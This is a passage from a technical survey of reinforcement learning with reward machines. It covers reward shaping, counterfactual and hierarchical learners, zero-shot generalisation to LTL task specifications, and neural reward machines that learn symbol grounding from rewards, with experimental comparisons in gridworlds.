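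The designer can remove the oddity by reversing the sign of the potential, so that $\Phi = v$. Breaking a decoration would then give a reward of $-0.9$ or $-1$, and each step of waiting $-0.09$ or $-0.1$. The optimal policies would again be the same. Giving bad endings their own potential would not work, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it does affect early training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, draw on an earlier proof that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding the potential to every starting entry. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2022 gridworld experiments, all entries started at 2, so shaping in the coffee task was equivalent to starting them at 1.1 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$. These are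 close to the highest possible values in those states, 0.9 and 1, which may be part of why shaping helped. If the entries had started at 0, shaping would have been equivalent to starting them at $-0.9$ and $-1$. Breaking a decoration has a true value of 0, so it would have looked better than any untried action, and the agent might have kept doing it for a long time.

Müller and Kudenko saw something similar in a gridworld with strongly negative potentials. In some runs, the agent learned the task very quickly. In others, it kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out, because ending there had earned a large shaped reward, and it didn't recover within 250,000 steps. In *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents that must obey safety rules, potentials from value iteration on an automaton made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.

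### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

In the 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with three alternatives: Q-learning on the cross-product, separately for each task; a hierarchical learner with one option per symbol; and the same hierarchical learner without the options that, according to the reward machine, were useless at that point. All of them used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. The researchers paused training every 100 steps to test the agent on all the tasks.

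The office environment had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, all without breaking a decoration. Over 30 trials, QRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. The hierarchical learners settled on suboptimal policies, and Q-learning hadn't found optimal ones after 50,000 steps. The crafting gridworld had ten tasks, tested on ten random maps with three trials each. QRM again did best, and the hierarchical learners' policies were suboptimal.

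The following year, Camacho and colleagues added shaping to QRM and ran each method 30 times per environment. Shaping sped up learning in both gridworlds but not in the environment with moving balls, where the agent used neural networks.

The 2022 experiments repeated the gridworld tests with CRM, HRM and the cross-product, each with and without shaping. They used 60 runs in the office world and six trials on each of ten maps in the crafting world. The researchers also tested agents with only one task to learn, because the 2018 results had led some people to think that QRM worked only with several tasks.

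| Method | Result in the two gridworlds | Effect of adding shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-product | slow in the office, "hopeless" in the crafting world | helped |
| CRM | learned optimal policies for all four office tasks, and did best overall | helped |
| HRM | fastest at first, then often settled on suboptimal policies | didn't help, and made results worse in the office |

Toro Icarte and colleagues don't know why shaping made HRM worse. On a single office task (coffee and mail together), CRM still beat the cross-product, but by less than with four tasks. That fits the explanation that CRM gains from reusing steps, since a single machine has fewer states to reuse them for.

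The two papers measure performance differently, so their graphs aren't directly comparable. The 2018 paper reports discounted reward and the 2022 paper reports average reward per step, both as a share of the best possible. If the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and another takes 104, the second policy scores $100/104 \approx 0.96$ by the 2022 measure. By the 2018 measure, it scores $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ if $\gamma = 0.8$. The 2018 measure can therefore give a slightly longer route a much lower score, and it probably makes the hierarchical learners' routes in that paper look worse than they were.

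### What the extra updates cost

CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but much more computation for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues give these average running times on one processor core, without shaping:

| Experiment | Cross-product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
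| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |

The ratios roughly match the number of updates per step. With ten crafting tasks, CRM makes 42 updates per step instead of one, and it took 38 times as long. HRM updates one option per edge. The researchers left out edges that return to the same state, which leaves 52 options, and HRM took 48 times as long.

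Shaping, by contrast, added almost nothing to the running times of CRM and HRM. The extra updates can run in parallel, so better hardware reduces the difference in running time.

Using more computing time to save steps is worthwhile when steps are slow and expensive, as they are on a real robot. In a fast simulator, the cross-product learner could take dozens of times as many steps in the same time, but the extra steps don't always help. For the robot running laps, the researchers let a learner without counterfactual experience continue for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and it still did no better than acting at random.

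### When the machine leaves out a way to do the task

QRM and CRM converge to policies that are optimal for the reward machine, but a machine may not include every way to do the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, using a crafting world where the agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. If the machine mentions only the iron bridge, the agent can't learn to make the rope bridge, even when the grass and toolshed are close by.

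Their solution is to describe the available actions to a planning program, which finds every valid plan and combines them into one machine. They compared this with machines built from a single plan, on ten maps of 41×41 cells for each of three tasks, and trained each agent for 10 million steps. The agents with the combined machine got higher rewards but learned more slowly. On one map, the task was to get either gold or a gem. The agent with the combined machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent limited to getting gold by way of a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one limited to getting gold by way of an iron bridge hadn't learned to complete the task.

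### Tasks with many parts in any order

The crafting machines have at most eight states, so the early experiments show little about larger tasks. Levina and colleagues tested tasks with more parts, which the agent can do in any order. The running times of CRM and HRM both grew exponentially with the number of parts, in CRM's case because it makes an update for every machine state.

Their alternative, QCoRM, learns one policy per part ("fetch box 1", "fetch box 2", "go to the station") instead of one per machine state, so the number of policies grows only linearly. A high-level policy chooses the order of the parts using an estimate, for each machine state, of how many steps remain to finish the task. To avoid the nearest-coffee problem, QCoRM lowers the reward for completing a part if the whole episode took longer than the best one so far. Without this adjustment, the agent settled on worse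 policies in the environment with moving balls.

They ran each method ten times, for up to a million steps. One test used 10×10 grids with two to eight boxes that disappear on collection:

| Method | Two boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| QCoRM | optimal | optimal, and the fastest to get there |
| CRM | learned more slowly than QCoRM | learned more slowly than QCoRM |
| HRM | fastest to converge | didn't converge |

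Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes, so the CRM agents with eight boxes used a more compact machine that Levina and colleagues also introduced. The ordinary machines ran out partly because Levina and colleagues built them with duplicate states for different orders of doing the task that leave the same work to do. The compact machine merges these duplicates, so it gives a fairer comparison between CRM and QCoRM, and QCoRM still learned faster. QCoRM also beat CRM when the task was to bring coffee to up to six offices, which don't disappear.

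Levina and colleagues prove that tabular QCoRM keeps the guarantee of optimality, but the proof doesn't seem to allow for one effect of sharing policies. The agent has a single policy for "get coffee", whatever it has to do afterwards. If it needs coffee twice, for offices at opposite ends of the building, the best station may be different each time. But if it passes through the same cell on both trips, it has to head for the same station from there both times. A CRM agent can choose a different station each time because it has separate table entries for each machine state.

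## Policies for tasks not seen in training

QRM and CRM are multi-task methods because one agent learns every reward machine on a list. Researchers also use "multi-task" for the harder problem of following a new specification with no further training, which they call zero-shot generalisation. If the agent may train a little on the new task first, they call it few-shot transfer.

A CRM agent can't generalise in this way, because its only information about the task is the number of the current machine state. Suppose the task is to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. The machine enters state 1 when the agent reaches the egg, so the agent learns to go to the pickaxe in state 1. In the machine for the bridge task, state 1 might mean that the agent has wood and still needs iron. A designer could also renumber the states of either machine without changing the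 task. The number is therefore useless on an unfamiliar machine, so researchers have looked for ways to give the policy a description of the remaining task.

### One Q-function for each remaining task

Toro Icarte and colleagues took a first step in 2018 with LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning (LPOPL), which identifies each stage of a task by its progressed formula. Before training, LPOPL progresses every task on the list, and every resulting formula, through every possible label until no new formulas appear. Each distinct formula gets its own Q-function. The agent acts on the Q-function for the formula that currently remains and updates all the Q-functions after each step, much as in QRM. Like QRM, LPOPL needs a correct labelling function, and its tabular version converges to an optimal policy for every task on the list.

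Two tasks share a Q-function whenever the same work remains in both. For example, after the agent gets wood for a plank or grass for a rope, the remaining task is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{toolshed}$. The ten crafting tasks have 32 stages in total when written as strict sequences, but LPOPL needs only 27 Q-functions for them.

LPOPL stores Q-functions for a fixed set of formulas, so it can perform a new task only if the task's formula is in that set. For example, an agent that has learned to make a bridge can also follow $\mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})$, because that is what remains of the bridge task once it has wood.

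### Reading the formula as a graph

In LTL2Action, Vaezipoor and colleagues train a single policy that takes the observation and the progressed formula as inputs. They turn the formula into a tree with a node for each symbol, connective and temporal operator, and pass it to a graph neural network, which gives every node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The formulas are all built from the same set of symbols and operators, so the network can process formulas it has never seen. The task sets contain up to $10^{39}$ tasks. The labelling function is again known and correct.

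The network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. To make this easier, Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain it in LTLBootcamp, a toy environment with no map, where each action makes one symbol true. Pannacci and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining in their gridworld. On tasks with something to avoid, all the pretrained agents had nearly converged within 5 million steps, while some agents without pretraining hadn't converged after 20 million. The pretraining took another 10 million steps, but in a much simpler environment. Freezing the pretrained network worked better than continuing to train it.

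Pannacci and colleagues also measured how well LTL2Action handles larger tasks than those in training. These are its results with correct labels, where success earns 1, failure $-1$ and running out of time 0:

| Kind of task | Size in training | Size in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences to complete in parallel | up to 4 sequences of up to 5 steps | same as training | 1.000 |
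| | | sequences of 15 steps | 0.999 |
| | | 12 sequences | 1.000 |
| Sequences with one item to avoid | up to 2 sequences of up to 3 steps | same as training | 0.992 |
| | | sequences of 5 steps | 0.745 |
| | | 3 sequences | 0.964 |

The agent can fail the tasks in the first group only by running out of time, which may explain why it did well even on very long ones. When tasks included something to avoid, two extra steps lowered the score a lot. If every episode ended in success or failure, an average of 0.745 would mean the agent succeeded about 87% of the time.

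### Lists of what to reach and what to avoid

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) interprets the temporal operators before the policy receives the task. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches it for paths from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It then turns each step of a path into a "reach" set of labels that move the automaton along the path and an "avoid" set of labels that move it anywhere else. Because the paths end in cycles, the method also works for tasks that never end, such as $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$, which LTL2Action can't handle.

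The policy reads the whole list with a recurrent network, from the last pair back to the first, since the earliest pairs matter most for the next action. It trains on random lists instead of formulas, starting with single goals. The reward is 1 for completing a list and $-1$ for triggering an "avoid" label. If a new formula allows several paths, the agent follows the one its learned value function scores highest. If told to reach green or yellow but never blue, it can therefore choose the zone with the safer route.

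Jackermeier and Abate also assume a known labelling function. Two of their environments recur in later work: LetterWorld, a 7×7 grid with letters in random cells, and ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. They tested complex formulas that the agents hadn't trained on:

| Environment | LTL2Action | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, five tasks | 41–79% success | 97–100% success |
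| ZoneEnv, six tasks | 14–93% success | 90–98% success |

LTL2Action did much worse here than in Pannacci and colleagues' gridworld. Their larger test formulas had the same form as the training formulas, whereas the test formulas here combine operators less regularly. A graph network may therefore generalise well to larger formulas of the same form but poorly to formulas of a new form.

Sets of labels become large when many symbols can be true together. With four symbols, the condition "$a$ but not $c$" covers the four labels {$a$}, {$a,b$}, {$a,d$} and {$a,b,d$}. With ten symbols, it covers 256. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces each set with the shortest equivalent formula, here $a \wedge \neg c$. Its method, StructLTL, builds a vector for the formula from vectors for its symbols, so what the agent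 learns about $a$ carries over to every condition that contains $a$.

GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), instead shortens the list. It gives the policy only what it must reach now and what it must avoid on the way there.

### Using the machine itself

A policy can also use a task description based on the automaton's structure. In RAD-embeddings, Yalcinkaya and colleagues pretrain a graph neural network to turn a finite automaton into a vector, which the policy receives as input. When Guo and colleagues tested this method with known labels, its average success rate fell from 90% to 82% in LetterWorld and from 94% to 70% in ZoneEnv as the formulas became more complex. They attribute the drop to automata unlike those used in pretraining. Fanti, Umili and Capobianco (2024) tried a fixed encoding that gives similar vectors to reward-machine states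 with similar meanings. Pannacci and colleagues, who include all three researchers, call the results mixed.

In *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer*, Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023) plan on the reward machine and give the policy only the next step of the plan. Their method, C-PREP, uses the same value iteration as reward shaping to find the transition that leads to the most reward, then passes that transition's label to the policy. It also gives the policy shaped rewards for progress. The designer must supply a labelling function and a program that generates the right machine for each new task.

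The tests of C-PREP used navigation and delivery tasks on 6×6 maps, where a new task could have new walls or locations as well as a new order of visits. On the most complex tasks, C-PREP's score before any further training was 12% to 37% better than that of the next-best method. With further training, the time it needed to reach a set level of performance improved by 23% to 42%.

The plan ignores distances because the machine doesn't include them. At the start of the bridge task, getting wood and getting iron look equally good if only one symbol can be true at a time, so C-PREP picks one at random, even if the other is next to the agent. The machine also depends on the choice of symbols. Azran and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes coffee in a mug or a glass. If the symbol `cup` covers both, the two tasks have the same machine and the robot can't tell which task it has been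 given.

*LTL-Transfer* (2022) reuses options instead of training one general policy. Given the machine for a new task, it removes every edge that no stored option can cross without first causing another transition. It then searches the remaining edges for paths to the accepting state and runs an option for the first edge of one of these paths. If the option doesn't move the machine forward, the agent discards it and tries another.

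First-order reward machines avoid part of the problem because one machine can work for any number of checkpoints, so its states keep their meaning from one map to the next. Ardon and colleagues report that this improves transfer. However, the labelling function must also identify each object and its colour, and a task with a different structure still needs a new machine.

### What the policy receives after the egg

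In the lava task, once the agent has reached the egg, the remaining formula is

$$\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\big(\text{pickaxe} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{door})\big)$$

Besides the observation of the grid, each method gives the policy something different:

| Method | Information about the task |
|---|---|
| CRM | the number 1 |
| LPOPL | none, but the formula selects which Q-function to use |
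| LTL2Action | a vector computed from the formula's tree, which has nine nodes |
| DeepLTL | reach {`pickaxe`}, avoid {`lava`}; then reach {`door`}, avoid {`lava`} |
| StructLTL | the same two steps, with formulas in place of sets |
| GenZ-LTL | reach `pickaxe`, avoid `lava` |
| RAD-embeddings | a vector computed from the automaton for the remaining task |
| Fanti and colleagues' encoding | a fixed vector for state 1, similar to those of states with similar meanings |
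| C-PREP | the label {`pickaxe`} |
| LTL-Transfer | none, but the agent runs an option that reaches the pickaxe without touching lava |

A first-order machine has no advantage here, because the task doesn't involve "all" of anything. C-PREP's label omits lava, so the policy has to learn from the shaped rewards that lava is bad. That works if every task forbids lava. If some tasks allow it, the policy would get the same label either way and couldn't determine when a shortcut across the lava is safe. GenZ-LTL includes the lava but leaves out the door, so the agent has no reason to prefer the pickaxe closer to the door.

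### Is it short-sighted to take one sub-task at a time?

Splitting a task into sub-tasks can lead to a poor route, because the best way to do one part may depend on the next, as with the two coffee stations. Toro Icarte and colleagues generated 1,000 crafting maps and kept the five where solving each sub-task separately gave the worst route compared with the best possible one. On these maps, the gap between LPOPL and agents with one option per symbol was especially clear.

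Besides wasting steps, the agent may make its task impossible to complete. Jackermeier and colleagues describe a room that locks when the agent enters it. If the agent goes in to complete the first sub-task and the second is outside, it can never finish. The same can happen in a crafting game with scarce materials, where an agent that turns its only wood into a plank can no longer make a stick.

Some methods show the policy which sub-goals come later. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, each option pursues one sub-goal but also receives the list of those that follow. DeepLTL's policy likewise reads its whole list. In LetterWorld, DeepLTL needed 7 to 12 steps on average, compared with 10 to 26 for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that plans a path through the automaton but then pursues one symbol at a time.

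Guo and colleagues argue that looking ahead has a cost, because a policy that reads long lists will meet lists unlike any it trained on. GenZ-LTL can practise every possible sub-goal in training, so a longer task only means more of the same. It also differs from DeepLTL in three other ways:

- It treats avoidance as a hard constraint, using a second value function that predicts the worst violation ahead.
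- If a sub-goal takes much longer than any did at the end of training, the agent switches to an alternative.
- Where possible, it simplifies the observations. The ZoneEnv robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour, and GenZ-LTL merges these into one reading for the target and one for everything to avoid. Reaching green while avoiding blue then looks the same as reaching yellow while avoiding red.

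Across 16 complex tasks in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded 93% to 100% of the time and DeepLTL 71% to 97%. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL found shorter routes when the lists were probably familiar from training, averaging 220 steps to GenZ-LTL's 255. On longer lists, DeepLTL needed 505 steps and GenZ-LTL 409.

These DeepLTL scores are lower than the original ones. On four LetterWorld tasks from Jackermeier and Abate's paper, Guo and colleagues measured 81% to 91%, whereas the paper reports at least 97% for all its LetterWorld tasks. Much of the difference may be due to how the agents chose actions. Guo and colleagues made the policies deterministic, while Jackermeier and Abate describe sampling actions from the policy's probabilities. A deterministic agent can walk in circles until time runs out, and nearly all of DeepLTL's failures on these four tasks were timeouts.

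Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is greedy and may miss a solution that exists. Their tests could hardly reveal this, because reaching a letter or a zone doesn't change the map. In February 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues tested the methods in a version of ZoneEnv where all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one:

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
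|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that need little foresight | 18–91% | 85–96% | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| Three that need foresight | 28–35% | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |

The objection therefore holds in environments where a step can't be undone. Elsewhere, taking one sub-goal at a time does little harm. On the five tasks in the first row, GenZ-LTL needed 3% to 20% fewer steps than StructLTL. That advantage came from the simplified observations, since without them GenZ-LTL needed more steps than StructLTL on all five.

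StructLTL has the best overall results in this comparison. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested it in a simulated warehouse, where the agent carries crates and vases between regions and several symbols are often true together. Its success rates on ten tasks ranged from 80% to 99%, compared with 52% to 99% for DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL's simplification doesn't apply in the warehouse, so they tested a version without it, which had success rates from 6% to 99% but beat StructLTL on one task.

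They then trained agents in the warehouse on conditions that combine at most two symbols and tested them on combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded 77% to 97% of the time and DeepLTL 4% to 78%. This supports the idea that building conditions out of their symbols helps an agent handle new conditions. But StructLTL needs a correct labelling function and advance knowledge of which combinations of symbols can occur in the environment.

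## Neural reward machines: a known task with unknown symbols

StructLTL, like almost every other method so far, needs a labelling function that is always correct. Suppose an agent has the task "reach the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order" and its eight-state machine, but sees only an image of the grid at each step. It doesn't know which pixels show a pickaxe, so it can't tell when the machine changes state and can't use the machine as a memory.

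Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, consider this the realistic case. A rule about the order of events often carries over from one domain to another, but recognising the events is a different problem in each.

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues listed two related open questions: how to determine the next machine state when an event detector is sometimes wrong, and how to learn a machine and a labelling function at the same time. They suggested that progress might require a differentiable version of reward machines, which gradient descent could train. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect a network's error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error.

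An ordinary reward machine blocks this calculation. Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.45 of showing a pickaxe and 0.55 of showing a door. The machine needs a single symbol, so it reads "door". If the pickaxe probability rises to 0.46, the machine still reads "door" and outputs the same reward, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't improve the network.

*Visual Reward Machines*, a 2023 workshop paper by Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, avoided this by passing the probabilities themselves through the machine. Three of the four researchers developed the idea into neural reward machines the following year.

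### How probabilities pass through the machine

Umili and colleagues define a neural reward machine as a tuple $\langle S, P, Q, R, q_0, \delta_{tp}, \delta_{rp}, sg \rangle$. $S$ is the set of environment states or observations, $P$ the symbols, $Q$ the machine states, $R$ a finite set of reward values and $q_0$ the initial machine state. The other three parts are functions that return probabilities:

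- The grounder $sg$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. It takes an observation and returns a probability for each symbol.
- The transition function $\delta_{tp}$ gives the probability that a symbol moves the machine from one state to another. A transition tensor $M_t$ stores these probabilities as a stack of square tables, one per symbol, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.
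- The reward function $\delta_{rp}$ gives the probability of each reward value in each machine state. A reward matrix $M_r$ stores these, with a row for each state and a column for each value.

The pickaxe, lava and door task has five symbols, counting the gem and the empty cell, so $M_t$ has $5 \times 8 \times 8 = 320$ entries. If the designer knows the machine, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the only uncertainty is in the grounder.

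At each step, the neural reward machine turns the observation $s^{(t)}$ into symbol probabilities $p^{(t)}$, then machine-state probabilities $q^{(t)}$, then reward probabilities $r^{(t)}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
p^{(t)} &= sg(s^{(t)}; \theta) \\
q^{(t)} &= \sum_{i} p^{(t)}[i]\,\big(q^{(t-1)} M_t[i]\big) \\
r^{(t)} &= q^{(t)} M_r
\end{aligned}$$

The second line computes where the machine would go for each possible symbol $i$ and averages the results, weighted by the symbol probabilities. If the grounder assigns probability 1 to a single symbol at every step, the neural reward machine reduces to an ordinary reward machine.

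The recursion has the same form as a recurrent neural network, but a person can interpret its state vector $q^{(t)}$ because each entry is the probability of one machine state.

### Two observations, worked through

Take the task "pickaxe, then door", with machine states "start", "pickaxe visited" and "done". The tables for the three symbols are

$$M_{\text{pickaxe}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad
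M_{\text{door}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad
M_{\text{empty}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The machine begins in "start" with certainty, so $q^{(0)} = (1, 0, 0)$. Suppose the grounder returns these probabilities for the first two observations:

| Observation | Pickaxe | Door | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

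Only a pickaxe moves the machine out of "start". After the first observation, the machine has therefore left "start" with probability 0.7 and stayed there with probability $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so $q^{(1)} = (0.3, 0.7, 0)$.

The second observation splits both probabilities. Of the 0.3 in "start", a tenth (0.03) moves to "pickaxe visited" and 0.27 stays. Of the 0.7 in "pickaxe visited", four fifths (0.56) moves to "done" and 0.14 stays. The result is $q^{(2)} = (0.27, 0.17, 0.56)$.

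Suppose the environment gives a reward only for finishing the task, and the agent receives it at step 2. The neural reward machine gave a probability of 0.56 to the task being complete at that step. The training error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the reward that occurred. At step 1, the machine correctly predicted no reward with probability 1, so the loss is $-\ln 1 = 0$. At step 2, the loss is $-\ln 0.56 \approx 0.58$.

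The only way to finish in two steps is to see the pickaxe first and the door second, so the 0.56 is just $0.7 \times 0.8$. The loss therefore separates into a part for each observation:

$$-\ln\big(p^{(1)}[\text{pickaxe}] \cdot p^{(2)}[\text{door}]\big) = -\ln 0.7 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.36 + 0.22$$

The reward came at step 2, but the loss also depends on the reading at step 1. Gradient descent uses the gradient for that earlier reading, which is computed by working backwards through the recursion. The loss changes by $-1/0.56$ per unit of probability in "done". That probability changes by 0.8 per unit of probability in "pickaxe visited" one step earlier, which changes by 1 per unit of $p^{(1)}[\text{pickaxe}]$. Multiplying these gives $-0.8/0.56 \approx -1.43$, so a higher pickaxe probability for the first image would lower the loss.

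A grounder's last layer turns raw scores into probabilities. If one update with a learning rate of 1 changed those scores directly, the first image's pickaxe probability would rise from 0.70 to about 0.79, and the second image's door probability would rise from 0.80 to about 0.84. The loss would fall to about 0.41. The update is the same as if someone had labelled the first image "pickaxe" and the second "door", even though nobody has labelled either.

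### Keeping a learned machine close to deterministic

When the machine is also unknown, $M_t$ and $M_r$ contain parameters to learn, and gradient descent could settle on a vague machine that is always partly in every state. Umili and colleagues counter this with a temperature $\tau$, above 0 and at most 1. The usual softmax function turns a row of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Their version divides the scores by $\tau$ first:

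$$\mathrm{softmax}_\tau(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(x/\tau)$$

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Temperature | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999, and nearly 0 for the others |

Lowering $\tau$ pushes each row towards a single 1, so the learned machine approaches an ordinary machine that a person can draw as a diagram. A machine the designer already knows consists of ones and zeros from the start, so it doesn't need this step. Dewidar and Umili learn both the machine and the grounder, and they also apply the temperature to the grounder so that it tends to pick one symbol.

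### Three ways to use it

The designer can fill in any of the three parts or leave them for training:

| Mode | Supplied by the designer | Learned | Needs rewards from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning | grounder, transitions, rewards | nothing | no |
| Pure learning | none of the three | grounder, transitions, rewards | yes |
| Mixture, for symbol grounding | transitions, rewards | grounder | yes |
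| Mixture, for automata learning | grounder | transitions, rewards | yes |

When used for pure reasoning, a neural reward machine works like an ordinary one. It can compute the rewards itself, and methods such as counterfactual experience and shaping can use it. The 2024 experiments concern symbol grounding, where the agent knows the machine but not the symbols. The earlier workshop paper also tested automata learning outside reinforcement learning, on seven small standard languages with noise added to the symbols. As the noise increased, the neural version lost less accuracy than a conventional program for inferring automata, which had to round each noisy symbol to the nearest definite one.

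### The training loop

For symbol grounding, the agent learns a policy and a grounder in alternation:

1. The designer's machine fills $M_t$ and $M_r$, and the grounder starts with random parameters.
2. At each step, the grounder reads the observation and the recursion updates the machine-state probabilities. The policy receives the observation together with these probabilities and chooses an action.
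3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards.
4. The system records each episode as a sequence of observations and a sequence of rewards.
5. At regular intervals, the grounder trains on the recorded episodes to reduce the cross-entropy between predicted and actual rewards. Then the loop continues from step 2 with the improved grounder.

At first, the machine-state probabilities are close to meaningless, so the policy has to learn from misleading information. The grounder can learn to recognize doors only if the policy brings the agent to them at the right time, but the policy can't do that reliably until the grounder tracks the task.

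### Why the grounder needs frequent rewards

The two-step example was unusually informative because only one sequence of symbols could explain the reward. In a successful 30-step episode of the same task, with a reward only at the end, the last image must show the door and at least one earlier image must show the pickaxe, but the reward doesn't indicate which. Of the roughly 206 trillion possible sequences of three symbols, about 7.8 billion fit the rewards.

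Failed episodes help even less. They can correct a grounder that wrongly predicts success, so Umili and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that failed episodes would give the grounder no feedback at all. In the worked example, if no reward had come at step 2, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$, and training would have lowered both probabilities. But nearly all episodes fail early in training, and a grounder that labels every image "empty" predicts every failed episode perfectly, so these episodes can't teach it to recognise anything.

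Their solution is a dense reward that depends on how far the machine state is from the nearest final state. Suppose the reward rises at steps 12 and 30 of the 30-step episode. Image 12 must show the pickaxe, because nothing else moves the machine out of "start", and image 30 must show the door. None of the first 11 images shows a pickaxe, and none of images 13 to 29 shows a door. If the agent had never reached the door, the rise at step 12 would still have revealed which image shows the pickaxe.

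Dense rewards don't fully determine which symbol each image shows. In the task with the pickaxe, lava and door, the machine has eight states but only four reward values, because states the same number of visits from the goal share a reward. The initial state is three visits away, three states are two visits away, three are one visit away, and the last is the goal. When the reward first rises, the image must show one of the three items, but it could be any of them. Some wrong assignments of symbols to images fit every reward, a problem called reasoning shortcuts.

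The researchers describe their dense reward as potential-based shaping, but they also describe assigning a reward value to each machine state. Strictly, potential-based shaping depends on the change from one state to the next. If the agent instead received the value of its current machine state at every step, the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies wouldn't apply.

### The first tests

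In the workshop paper, the agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to the door, without touching lava. Umili and colleagues first trained the grounder without reinforcement learning, using images and rewards from 40 simulated episodes of 30 steps each, half of them successful. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

The system learned to predict the rewards with top accuracy, but it didn't always label the images correctly. It could confuse the gem with the pickaxe, because the two items play identical roles in the task and the system can't use the rewards to distinguish them. This confusion does no harm here if the grounder swaps the names consistently. The machine then enters the state "gem collected" when the agent has the pickaxe, and the agent still needs one more item and the door.

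A conventional network that combined image processing with a recurrent memory reached only 40% accuracy on the sequences and almost never predicted the two rarest reward values. However, 32 training episodes are very few for such a network, which has to infer the rules of the task as well as recognise the items.

They then trained the grounder and the policy together for 1,000 episodes with three random seeds, updating the grounder every 40 episodes. The agent earned more reward than one with a recurrent network. Reward predictions were accurate almost from the beginning, but the labels for individual images became accurate only after about 800 episodes. The researchers attribute this delay to the door, which the grounder can learn only from episodes that complete the task. Accurate reward predictions are therefore weak evidence that a grounder labels images correctly, at least while most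 episodes fail.

### Eight tasks on two grids

For the 2024 paper, Umili and colleagues tested eight tasks, in two classes. The numbers of machine states below follow from the formulas:

| Class | Task | Machine states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | visit $a$ and $b$ | 4 |
| 1 | visit $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 8 |
| 1 | visit $a$, then $b$ | 3 |
| 1 | visit $a$, then $b$, and $c$ at any time | 6 |
| 2 | visit $a$ and $b$, avoid $c$ | 5 |
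| 2 | visit $a$ and $b$, avoid $c$ and $d$ | 5 |
| 2 | visit $a$, then $b$, avoid $c$ | 4 |
| 2 | visit $a$, then $b$, avoid $c$ and $d$ | 4 |

The agent attempted each task in a "map" version, where it observed only its coordinates, and an "image" version, where it observed a picture of the grid. The researchers scaled the dense rewards so that the highest possible total was always 100.

All the agents learned with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an on-policy method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the return. As in the training of policy sketches, actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The agents differed only in how they kept track of the past:

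| Agent | Memory | What it knows besides the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | learned vector from an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network | nothing |
| Neural reward machine | estimated machine-state probabilities | the task |
| Ordinary reward machine | true machine state | the task and the labelling function |

Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The policy learned every five steps and the grounder every 120 episodes, so the grounder had about 83 training sessions, each with up to 100 passes through its data. The grounder was a small three-layer network for coordinates and a convolutional network, which detects local visual patterns, for images. Each combination of task, version and agent was run with five random seeds, for a total of 240 runs.

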